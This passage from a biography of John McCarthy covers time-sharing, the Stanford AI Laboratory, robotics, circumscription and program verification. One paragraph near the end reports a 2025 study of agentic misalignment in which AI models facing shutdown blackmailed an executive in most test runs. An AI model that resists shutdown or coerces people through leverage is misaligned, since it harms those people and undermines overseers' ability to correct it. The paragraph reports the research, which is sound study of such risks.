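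Morse then asked McCarthy whether he would hand the project over to Herbert Teager, a new assistant professor of electrical engineering. McCarthy agreed, because AI was his main interest. Teager persuaded IBM to add memory protection to MIT's 7090. This surprised McCarthy, who had also wrongly expected the change to slow the machine badly. But Teager's plans for the operating system stalled because they were too ambitious for his small group.

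In 1961 Fernando Corbató, the Center's associate director, decided to build something more modest with two of his programmers, Marjorie Merwin (later Daggett) and Robert Daley. They called it the Compatible Time-Sharing System, or CTSS. *An Experimental Time-Sharing System* (Corbató, Daggett and Daley, 1962) described a version for three people at typewriters, with the ordinary batch queue as a fourth user. A supervisor program permanently occupied 5,000 words of memory, and the users took turns with the other 27,000. The supervisor ran one person's program briefly, copied it to magnetic tape, then read in and ran the next person's. It skipped any program that was waiting for its user to type. When nobody at a typewriter needed the computer, it worked on the batch queue, so MIT could introduce time-sharing without giving up its old programs. Users soon found a delay of even a fraction of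 a minute exasperating.

Accounts differ about when CTSS first ran. McCarthy remembered a demonstration some time in 1962, and Stanford University's biography of him gives June 1962. Walden and Van Vleck (2011), in *The Compatible Time Sharing System (1961–1973)*, and Corbató (2014), in *Early Days*, give November 1961, which is almost certainly right. In the paper they presented on 3 May 1962, Corbató and his colleagues noted that their experience came from the 709 and that they could not yet use the system on its replacement, the 7090. CTSS must therefore have run before the change of machines that spring. June 1962 may be when it first worked on the 7090. Regular service to MIT users began in the summer of 1963.

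### The PDP-1 at Bolt Beranek and Newman

From about 1960 McCarthy was also a consultant to Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), an acoustics research firm in the Boston area. He assumed time-sharing needed a big computer, but Edward Fredkin of BBN thought the PDP-1, a small machine made by Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), would do. McCarthy objected that it would need interrupts and a fast way to swap programs in and out of memory, and Fredkin replied that they could get both. Fredkin designed the additions, persuaded DEC's chief engineer, Ben Gurley, to build them, and then left BBN. McCarthy directed the technical work one day a week. He redesigned the way the computer addressed extra memory and supervised Sheldon Boilen, who wrote the programs.

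McCarthy thought BBN had finished first, in the summer of 1962. The Computer History Museum's *Timesharing* puts the demonstration in September 1962. Both dates are well after the first showing of CTSS. The museum credits the system to Fredkin and to Jack Dennis of MIT, but it seems to have treated two projects as one. *Time Sharing Debugging for a Small Computer* (McCarthy, Boilen and colleagues, 1963) presented the BBN system, and Dennis was not one of its four authors. He led a separate project on a PDP-1 that DEC had given to MIT. According to *PDP 1 Lecture* (1990), the MIT system was demonstrated at the end of 1963.

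BBN never put its system into regular use, since the firm had so few computer users that they were content to book the whole machine. It installed a larger version at Massachusetts General Hospital, but that system failed, and McCarthy judged the project premature. The BBN work mattered more for its effect on J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist and vice president of the firm who would soon control a large research budget.

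McCarthy contributed to time-sharing at MIT mainly by persuading other people to build it. Corbató told Walden and Van Vleck that nobody argued better for interactive computing. Corbató and his colleagues built the system that showed it worked, and McCarthy left MIT without having seen the system.

### Strachey's rival claim

For years many people credited time-sharing to the British computer scientist Christopher Strachey, who gave a paper on it in Paris in June 1959. MIT's own 1963 manual, *The Compatible Time-Sharing System*, calls this the first paper on time-shared computers. In *The Birth of Time-Shared Computing*, Fano (1985) put McCarthy's memo first but said that Strachey had made essentially the same suggestion.

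The two proposals had different aims. In *Time sharing in large fast computers*, Strachey wanted to keep an expensive machine busy. His computer would hold up to four programs: a long calculation to fill the gaps, a series of short jobs, an engineer's test, and a program that its author was checking at a special console. Whenever one had to wait, another would run. He worked out memory protection in far more detail than McCarthy did. Registers would mark the limits of each program's area of memory, and only a permanent supervisor program could change them. But there would be only one console for a programmer, so most users would still have to hand in their work and wait.

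Strachey wrote to Donald Knuth on 1 May 1974 that he had not envisaged "the sort of console system which is now so confusingly called time sharing". He had mainly meant running several programs together, and still thought his use of the term more natural. McCarthy kept a copy of the letter in the same computer file as his own memo. In an undated description reproduced in Bodleian Libraries' *Paper, 1959*, Strachey called his work "probably the first paper to discuss time-sharing". The two statements are compatible if "time-sharing" in the second mainly means running several programs together.

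Some of the confusion was McCarthy's own fault. He had read Strachey's paper carelessly and cited it in a 1961 lecture as if he and Strachey meant the same thing. He complained when Corbató and Robert Fano credited Strachey in *Scientific American* in 1966, and Corbató was surprised to find the 1959 memo in the files. In their correction, Corbató and Fano wrote that McCarthy and Strachey had developed the idea independently. McCarthy rejected this too, because he thought continuous access for each user was not Strachey's idea. That goes slightly too far, since Strachey did write that to each operator the computer "appears to behave as a separate machine". But the plan for many people to work at terminals was McCarthy's, and he wrote it down first.

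### Leaving MIT

Around 1960 MIT set up a two-level committee to plan its future computing. Two of the professors on the upper level, Morse and Albert Hill, were not on speaking terms, and McCarthy told Aspray that the upper level might never have met. Teager chaired the lower level, which had 15 members. After a couple of months without agreement, he called a meeting and produced a finished 137-page report, which recommended buying IBM's giant Stretch computer. The other members revolted and re-formed the committee with McCarthy as chairman. In April 1961 they issued a 47-page report in favour of a large central time-sharing system.

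That spring McCarthy also lectured at MIT's centennial celebrations, where he suggested that computing could become a public utility. The idea drew Fano into the field, and he began to compare the distribution of computing power with that of electricity. Others disliked the approach. Fano remembered that Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, thought it morally wrong to let anyone type an instruction into a computer.

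McCarthy's committee wanted MIT to ask manufacturers for proposals and then ask the government for the money. MIT delayed, partly because the committee's cautious cost estimates were very high. IBM also asked MIT's president, Julius Stratton, to wait, and hinted that it might meet the university's needs at little or no cost. IBM's new computers took longer than expected, and a lawsuit over the patent on magnetic-core memory strained its relations with MIT. Stratton then proposed surveying MIT's computer users about demand for time-sharing. McCarthy compared this to asking ditch diggers whether they needed steam shovels, and refused to do it.

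At about this time George Forsythe invited him back to Stanford to help create a computer science department, and McCarthy moved in autumn 1962. Frustration contributed to the move, but Stanford also promoted him from assistant to full professor, and he was happy to return to California. He later conceded that MIT would have done better to follow Teager's advice and buy the Stretch.

Licklider had become the first head of ARPA's computing office, and he came to MIT that autumn, just after McCarthy had left, with $10 million to offer. Fano organised the response, Project MAC, which began in 1963 and bought a second computer to run CTSS. Earnest (1995), in *SAIL Away*, says that McCarthy turned down an invitation to head Project MAC. McCarthy's own version is likelier. He had heard that Licklider wanted him for the job and was disappointed by his departure, which would explain why nobody could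 make him a formal offer.

### A laboratory in the foothills

At Stanford, McCarthy received a basic PDP-1 from DEC, more or less as a gift, and asked Licklider for money to do AI. Licklider was annoyed with him at first, and worried that he and McCarthy had been "too close at BBN". He eventually awarded McCarthy a small contract, which supported six people from 15 June 1963.

McCarthy also won a grant from the National Science Foundation with Patrick Suppes, who wanted to use computers for teaching. They turned the PDP-1 into a time-sharing system with 12 display screens instead of the typewriters that earlier general-purpose systems had used. Users could send heavy calculations through a shared disk to the university's IBM 7090, which ran them in its batch queue and returned the results to the screen. The staff called the system Zeus or Thor, and Suppes used it until about 1970.

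McCarthy soon wanted a bigger computer. He expected to run programs that reasoned in logic, and these would need Lisp with a very large memory. DEC's new PDP-6 cost about as much as 30 years of one person's work, and he admitted that he set up a large project partly to get a large computer. ARPA agreed to pay. Les Earnest, an engineer who had worked on the SAGE air-defence system, arrived in late 1965 to manage the expansion.

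The machine came in June 1966, with 64,000 words of memory in eight large cabinets. The project had outgrown the campus, so that summer it moved five miles away to the D. C. Power Laboratory in the foothills. General Telephone and Electronics had almost finished the building when it decided to put its laboratory in New Jersey instead, and Stanford did not know what to do with it.

The project had 15 people in January 1965, just over 100 by early 1968 and 128 in June 1973. By then ARPA was paying for about two-thirds of them, at least in part. Over the ten years from June 1963 the Stanford laboratory spent $9.2 million of ARPA's money, 43% of it on people and 26% on computers and other equipment. In 1971 it began to put a display terminal on everyone's desk, apparently before any other computer centre. Two years later the system had 64 terminals and was chronically overloaded, mainly for lack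 of processor time, a problem McCarthy had failed to foresee in 1959.

### Robots and the water pump

McCarthy took up robotics because he disliked the usual approach to pattern recognition. Researchers in the 1950s treated a pattern as a combination of simple features, and their programs reported only whether it was present. McCarthy's slogan was "Description, not mere discrimination." A robot that has to pick up an object needs more information than whether the object is present, such as what parts it has and how they fit together.

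In his first proposal, McCarthy promised that within a couple of years a robot would assemble a Heathkit, an electronics kit that required wiring and soldering. He expected to buy suitable arms from the makers of remote-controlled equipment for handling radioactive material, but did not realise that such arms had hardly improved since the Second World War. The laboratory began with an artificial arm from a hospital, and by spring 1967 it could find blocks on a table and sort them into stacks by size. Victor Scheinman's purpose-built electric arm followed in December 1970.

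With this arm, Richard Paul, Karl Pingle and Robert Bolles programmed the assembly of a car's water pump, which they filmed in April 1973. It went as follows:

1. A camera locates the pump base, and the arm moves it into a standard position against fixed stops.
2. The hand puts a pin in each of two screw holes, feeling around for the hole if necessary. The pins will keep the other parts in line.
3. The hand lowers the gasket over the pins, and the camera checks its position.
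4. The hand finds the cover by touch, within about a quarter of an inch of where it should be, and places it over the pins.
5. The hand picks up a power screwdriver, takes a screw from a feeder and drives it in, then does the same with a second screw.
6. The hand removes the pins, puts in four more screws and tests that the pump turns freely.

The main program had ten commands, such as ALIGN and GASKET, each standing for a sequence of movements. Programmers could use the same language for other tasks and adapt it to other arms. But the tools stood in fixed places, the vision programs were useful only for this pump, and people had supplied nearly all the description in advance. Gerald Agin's 1972 programs for describing curved objects came closer to what McCarthy had wanted.

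### McCarthy, Earnest and the researchers

McCarthy said he simply announced the laboratory and appointed himself director. He went to Washington as rarely as possible and would have liked to get his money "by mail order". Earnest put the proposals together and ran the laboratory. Earnest also started the project that combined a camera with a robot arm, which Jerome Feldman took over, and built a robot vehicle, which McCarthy took over. Hans Moravec later programmed the vehicle to navigate on its own. In 1979 it crossed a room full of chairs in about five hours, stopping after every metre for 10 to 15 minutes to compute its next move.

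McCarthy proposed speech recognition to Raj Reddy as a thesis topic, and told him he needed only a microphone and a converter to turn its signal into numbers. By 1969 Reddy's group could direct the robot arm by voice to pick up a particular block. Other projects were largely independent of McCarthy. John Chowning discovered an efficient way to synthesise musical sounds, which Yamaha licensed. Kenneth Colby wrote PARRY, a program that answered questions as a person with paranoia might. Anthony Hearn developed the algebra system REDUCE, and Robin Milner wrote a program for checking proofs about other programs. Edward Feigenbaum and Joshua Lederberg's DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of organic molecules, began inside the project in 1965 and had its own ARPA budget from 1970.

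Stanford University's biography lists Microsoft and Amazon among the laboratory's direct or indirect offshoots, which is an exaggeration. The link to Sun Microsystems is stronger, since Andy Bechtolsheim designed the first Sun workstation with the laboratory's circuit-drawing program. McCarthy deserves credit for obtaining the laboratory's computer and funding and for letting people there work independently, but not for their results.

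ARPA left the laboratory alone at first. Around 1970 its officials began to demand results within two years, and said they would stop funding robotics because they wanted "things that go bang". They sometimes cut the budget, but McCarthy found that their doctrines changed much more than the work they paid for, and his laboratory never gave up robotics.

### Founding dates and closure

Sources give different dates for the laboratory's founding because they count from different events. Stanford Engineering's *60 Years of Artificial Intelligence at Stanford* counts from McCarthy's arrival in 1962. Hartwig and Johnson (2011), in *Guide to the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory Records*, give 1963, the year of the first ARPA contract. The staff celebrated the laboratory's 25th birthday in June 1991, which implies a start in 1966, when the PDP-6 arrived. The name dates from 1972, when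 Earnest suggested that the project call itself the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The best date for the start of organised, funded research is 1963.

The laboratory also ended gradually. In 1979 it moved back to the main campus to join the computer science department in Margaret Jacks Hall. The next year McCarthy dissolved it as an organisation because he no longer wanted to be responsible for raising money for other people. He laid off Earnest and the business manager. The leaders of the research groups, among them Zohar Manna, David Luckham and Thomas Binford, were by then senior enough to find their own funds. Users kept the old time-sharing computer running until 4 October 1991, more than a decade after the laboratory closed. Stanford reopened the laboratory in 2004 with Sebastian Thrun as director.

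## Common-sense logic, awards and the later Stanford years

McCarthy wanted Lisp, time-sharing and the Stanford laboratory's large computer partly for one program, the Advice Taker. He proposed it in 1958 in a paper, *Programs with Common Sense*, at a conference in Teddington, near London. Nobody built the program as he described it, but the problems it raised occupied him for the rest of his life.

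### The Advice Taker

Programs of the time could learn only in ways their programmers had anticipated. Samuel's checkers program adjusted the weights it gave to features of a position, but it could not have discovered a general principle of the game. McCarthy argued that a program can learn only what it can also be told, so he decided to start with telling. Users would give the Advice Taker statements in formal logic about the world and about what they wanted, without needing to know how the program worked. McCarthy said that a program had common sense if it automatically deduced a wide enough range of immediate consequences from what people told it and what it already knew.

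His example was a person sitting at a desk at home who wants to get to the airport. The program starts with facts such as at(I, desk), at(desk, home) and at(car, home), and with rules about walking and driving. It then reasons roughly like this:

1. I am at my desk and the desk is at home, so I am at home. The car is there too.
2. People can walk between any two places at home, so I can walk from the desk to the car.
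3. My home and the airport are both in the county, and people can drive between places in the county. Once I am at the car, I can drive to the airport.
4. Walking to the car and then driving would therefore get me where I want to be.
5. I should take the first step of a plan that achieves what I want, so do(go(desk, car, walking)).

On deducing a sentence that begins with "do", the program carries out the action.

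The philosopher and linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel told the conference that *Programs with Common Sense* belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". According to the printed discussion, he asked why the traveller should not call a taxi or cancel the flight, and pointed out that the argument ignored time. He also asked how a machine with millions of facts in its memory would pick out the relevant ones. He thought a sound argument would have to be many orders of magnitude more complex.

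McCarthy replied that he had meant the example to show what kinds of reasoning were involved, not to serve as a practical problem. He believed that the conceptual difficulties already arose in examples this small, and that once someone had solved them it would be easy to make the model more complex. He was right about the first point, since he spent the next thirty years on difficulties that appear in examples just as small. But Bar-Hillel was more accurate about how much work remained.

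### Situations, frames and qualifications

The airport example lacked a good way to describe how actions change the facts. McCarthy began to develop one in a 1963 memo. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), he and Hayes developed it into what is now called the situation calculus. A situation is the complete state of the universe at an instant. Nobody can describe a whole situation, so a program works with a few facts about it. A fluent is anything whose value depends on the situation, such as whether it is raining in a certain place. The expression result(p, a, s) stands for the situation that results when person p performs action a in situation s.

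One of their rules, in slightly simpler notation, concerns a safe and a key:

at(p, safe, s) ∧ has(p, key, s) ∧ fits(key, safe) → open(safe, result(p, unlock(safe, key), s))

If p is at the safe and has a key that fits it, then the safe is open in the situation that results when p uses the key. A program can plan by looking for a series of actions that provably leads to a situation in which its goal is true.

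McCarthy and Hayes then tried to prove that a person could get into conversation with someone by looking up his number and dialling it. Their premises seemed sufficient, but the proof failed because nothing in them ruled out that looking up the number had made the telephone disappear, or that the other person was no longer at home. They could add statements that these things stayed the same, but with n actions and m fluents they might need mn such statements. A program that knew of 100 actions and 1,000 fluents might need 100,000, nearly all about things that obviously do not change. The problem of stating concisely what an action leaves unchanged is called the frame problem.

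The qualification problem is the difficulty of listing every condition for an action to succeed, since somebody can always add another. To cross a river in a rowboat, for example, one needs oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and the right size for each other. In his 1980 paper *Circumscription*, McCarthy illustrated the problem with the puzzle of three missionaries and three cannibals who must cross a river in a boat for two, without the cannibals outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. He imagined giving it to a man who suggests walking half a mile to a bridge, because the puzzle doesn't say there isn't one. If you rule out bridges, he proposes a helicopter. When you tell him the solution, he objects that the boat might leak, or that a sea monster might swallow it.

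Ordinary logic provides no answer to this man because it is monotonic, meaning that whatever follows from a set of facts still follows when someone adds more facts. People instead assume that there is no bridge, and give up the assumption as soon as someone mentions one. McCarthy did not think probabilities would help, because people think of the normal case first and usually never consider sea monsters, so they assign no probability to them.

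### How circumscription works

Circumscription was McCarthy's method for reasoning of this kind. It adds to a set of facts the assumption that some property, usually being abnormal, applies to as few things as possible. Take two facts:

- Birds that are not abnormal fly.
- Tweety is a bird.

It does not follow in ordinary logic that Tweety flies, since Tweety might be abnormal. If Tweety is the only thing in the world, there are four cases to consider:

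| Is Tweety abnormal? | Does Tweety fly? | Do the facts allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | No |
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes |

Circumscription keeps the allowed cases with the smallest set of abnormal things. Nothing is abnormal in the top row, while Tweety is abnormal in the other two, so circumscription keeps only the top row and the program concludes that Tweety flies. If we then add the fact that Tweety does not fly, only the bottom row is still allowed, so the program withdraws its conclusion and infers that Tweety is abnormal.

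The comparison works only if "flies" may change along with "abnormal". The 1980 version kept everything except the minimised property fixed. The bottom row could then be compared only with the other case in which Tweety does not fly, which is impossible. Both the top and bottom rows therefore remained, so it was impossible to conclude whether Tweety flies. TU Dresden's lecture slides *Introduction to Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (2017) use this same example to show that the early version cannot handle default assumptions. In *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge* (1986), McCarthy introduced a more general version in which other properties can vary.

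In symbols, let A(ab, flies) stand for the two facts together, with "ab" for "abnormal". The circumscription is

A(ab, flies) ∧ ∀ab′ ∀flies′ [A(ab′, flies′) ∧ ∀x(ab′(x) → ab(x)) → ∀x(ab(x) → ab′(x))]

The part in square brackets means that no smaller choice of ab fits the facts. If another pair of properties, ab′ and flies′, also fits them, and everything that is ab′ is also ab, then ab and ab′ are the same. To use the formula, we look for a helpful substitution. Let ab′ be true of nothing and flies′ be true of exactly the birds. The facts still hold, because all birds are birds and Tweety is one. So nothing is abnormal, and Tweety flies. If we add that Tweety does not fly, this substitution no longer fits the facts, and the proof fails.

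McCarthy used birds as an example because Minsky had. In *A Bird Can Fly* (1982), McCarthy recalled that Minsky's presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence that August had cited ostriches, penguins, dead birds and birds with casts on their wings as a difficulty for logic. McCarthy responded by making abnormality apply to one aspect of a thing at a time. A penguin is abnormal with respect to flying, but a program can still assume that it has feathers.

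Larger examples caused more problems. McCarthy's 1985 draft of the 1986 paper described a case that had come up just before his deadline. Suppose that things in general do not normally fly, that canaries normally do, and that Tweety is a canary. Tweety must be an exception to one of the two rules, but plain circumscription does not determine which. McCarthy hoped to solve this by giving some kinds of abnormality priority over others, but had not worked out how to state the priorities in general. Some of his axioms also led to the conclusion that there were no ostriches, because none had been mentioned.

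### The dispute over logic

Circumscription seemed to offer a solution to the frame problem too. One could say that things keep their location and colour unless they are abnormal with respect to some event, and then minimise abnormality. In notes from February 1985, McCarthy agreed with Drew McDermott of Yale, who had also worked on nonmonotonic logic, that this kind of reasoning had essentially solved the frame problem in its narrow sense.

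Both men were too optimistic. McDermott and his student Steve Hanks soon found a counterexample, which became famous as the Yale shooting problem. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at a man called Fred. The assumptions are that a loaded gun kills when fired and that everything else stays the same unless it is abnormal. We expect the gun to stay loaded and Fred to die, but the assumptions also allow a story in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait and Fred lives. Each story has one abnormal change, Fred's death in the first and the gun's unloading in the second. Neither set of abnormalities contains the other, so circumscription keeps both stories and does not establish that Fred dies.

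Researchers found ways around this, mostly by stating what causes what. Raymond Reiter of the University of Toronto published an influential solution in 1991. For each fluent, he wrote a single axiom covering every action that affects it. For example, a gun is loaded after an action if the action was loading it, or if it was already loaded and the action was neither unloading nor firing it. This method needs roughly one axiom per fluent, instead of mn in total, and only ordinary logic for simple cases.

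McDermott drew a much broader conclusion in *A Critique of Pure Reason* (1987), where he gave up the programme of writing down common-sense knowledge in logic before considering the programs that would use it. He argued that very little of human thinking is deduction, and that nonmonotonic logics had not overcome this limitation. Without a program that used the knowledge, he thought, there was no good way to tell whether the axioms were right.

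Nilsson quotes McCarthy as holding that logic is as inevitable for AI as calculus is for physical systems. McCarthy also thought that sentences had an advantage over programs, because a sentence can be true in many more contexts than a program can be useful in. The comparison with calculus is not very persuasive. Physicists accepted calculus because it gave them correct predictions, whereas logicians were still struggling to prove that Fred, shot with a loaded gun, was dead. McDermott's criticism did not end the research, but it helps explain why the research became a speciality. The 2024 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003) says that work on knowledge representation has mostly absorbed McCarthy's philosophical projects.

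In 2007 McCarthy claimed that learning programs would not acquire concepts such as secrecy. Language models, which learn mainly by predicting text, have since proved him wrong. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), the AI company Anthropic gave models control of email at a fictional firm. The emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down and that he was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Blackmail requires working out who knows a fact and how much someone wants to keep it from others. The models learned about secrecy from training text that is full of it, without anyone writing axioms for it.

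### Proving programs correct

McCarthy had more lasting success with logic when he applied it to programs. In the early 1960s he proposed that programmers should prove that a program meets its specification, and have a computer check the proof, instead of debugging by trial and error.

In 1967 he and James Painter worked this out for a tiny compiler. It translated sums of numbers and variables into instructions for a machine with one accumulator, a register that holds the current result. To compile a sum, it compiled the left part, stored the result in a free memory location, compiled the right part using only later locations, and then added the stored value. For x + 3 this gives:

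1. Load x.
2. Store it in location t.
3. Load 3.
4. Add the contents of t.

McCarthy and Painter defined exactly what an expression means and what each instruction does. They then proved by induction that the compiled program always leaves the expression's value in the accumulator and never changes anything stored in earlier locations. A single number or variable needs only one instruction, which is plainly correct. If the compiler handles both parts of a sum correctly, the four steps above handle the whole sum correctly, because the code for the right part cannot overwrite the stored value of the left part. Nilsson calls this the first proof that a compiler was correct.

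They did the proof by hand, though their aim was to have computers check such proofs. Robin Milner and Richard Weyhrauch did this for a small compiler at the Stanford laboratory in 1972. In the 1980s McCarthy himself used Jussi Ketonen's proof checker, EKL, to verify a complete proof of one of his bird examples. By 2026, engineers had machine-checked proofs for CompCert, a compiler for most of the C language, and for the operating-system kernel seL4. Mathematicians were using proof checkers such as Lean for research, and AI systems were writing many of the proofs.

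### The Lighthill report and machine minds

In 1973 the applied mathematician James Lighthill published a damaging report on AI for Britain's Science Research Council. He considered automation and computer models of the brain worthwhile, but thought the general work on robots meant to connect them had failed. McCarthy objected that Lighthill had left out AI's actual subject, the study of how to solve problems and achieve goals, whether the solver is an animal or a machine. In his review, which Nilsson quotes, McCarthy called AI "only moderately successful" so far, with progress perhaps faster than in most social sciences and slower than in many physical sciences.

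McCarthy thought that people and machines were both deterministic, and that both could have free will if they could consider several actions and choose among them. His favourite summary came from his daughter Sarah, who said at the age of four, "I can, but I won't".

McCarthy and Hayes made this precise by returning to the interacting automata that McCarthy had rejected as a way of representing knowledge. They defined what one automaton can do by disconnecting it from the others and considering every possible sequence of signals in place of the ones it would really send. In their example, one automaton adds the signals it receives from another to a running total. The sender's rule makes it send 2 at the first step and 1 at each step after that, so the total goes 0, 2, 3, 4. The total would be 1 if the sender's first signal were 1, so the sender can make the total 1, although it never will.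 A program that decides by reasoning must compare its options before it has determined what it will do, so it needs this sense of "can". McCarthy wanted a notion that a robot could use, though it will not satisfy philosophers who think that free will requires a truly open future.

He treated consciousness in the same practical way, as a collection of interacting processes rather than a single thing. He thought a robot would need some of these processes, such as the ability to observe its own beliefs and reason about them. He did not expect human-like emotions to appear by themselves in an intelligent machine. Someone would have to add them, and he thought this would be a mistake because it would complicate people's relations with robots. His short story *The Robot and the Baby* (2001) is about a household robot designed not to look or act human, so that children will not become attached to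 it. The robot has to pretend to love a neglected baby in order to save him.

McCarthy thought that human-level AI would need new fundamental ideas, and that nobody could therefore predict when it would arrive. He said people understood their own mental processes "only slightly better than a fish understands swimming". He and Hayes saw one way to succeed without understanding intelligence, which was to let programs evolve in a demanding environment. In 1969 they warned that this seemed dangerous, because a program whose designer did not understand it "might get out of control".

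He was less cautious about chess. In 1968, at a party during a conference in Edinburgh, he bet the Scottish champion David Levy that a computer would beat Levy in a match within ten years. Accounts give the stake as either £500 or £1,250, most likely because McCarthy bet £500 and the total rose to £1,250 after Donald Michie, Seymour Papert and Ed Kozdrowicki joined in against Levy. Levy won the bet in 1978 when he beat the program Chess 4.7 in Toronto by 3½ games to 1½.

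### Awards and last years

The Association for Computing Machinery gave McCarthy its Turing Award in 1971. The citation names his lecture, "The Present State of Research on Artificial Intelligence", and gives little reason for the award beyond the considerable recognition he had achieved in the area it covered. McCarthy remembered the lecture's title as "Generality in Artificial Intelligence". He could not write it up to his satisfaction, and did not publish an essay under that name until 1987. In the essay, he wrote that AI programs still lacked generality, as they had in 1958 and 1971, and that a small addition to what a program was meant to do often meant rewriting it completely.

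McCarthy received the first research excellence award of the International Joint Conferences on Artificial Intelligence in 1985. The Inamori Foundation awarded him the Kyoto Prize in 1988 for his part in founding artificial intelligence and for Lisp. The citation for his 1990 National Medal of Science lists Lisp, the mathematical theory of computation, time-sharing and the use of logic in programs that reason with common sense. It also credits him with naming the field of artificial intelligence and thereby defining it. He received a Benjamin Franklin Medal in 2003.

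McCarthy's politics moved a long way from his parents' communism. In 1949 he joined a local Communist Party cell whose other members were a cleaning woman and a gardener, but he soon left. In the 1980s he smuggled a fax machine and a copier to the Soviet dissident Larisa Bogoraz. At Stanford he organised a petition when the administration restricted access to an online joke newsletter, and the administration backed down. By then he was quite conservative, and he used his web pages to argue with environmentalists that material progress was desirable and sustainable.

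McCarthy retired from Stanford on 1 January 2001, though his last two doctoral students finished in 2002 and 2003. He kept writing about the problems he had raised at Teddington. *The Philosophy of AI and the AI of Philosophy*, a draft from April 2006, discusses what a machine must assume about the world before it can reason about it, and includes some advice for philosophers. He died on 24 October 2011, aged 84.
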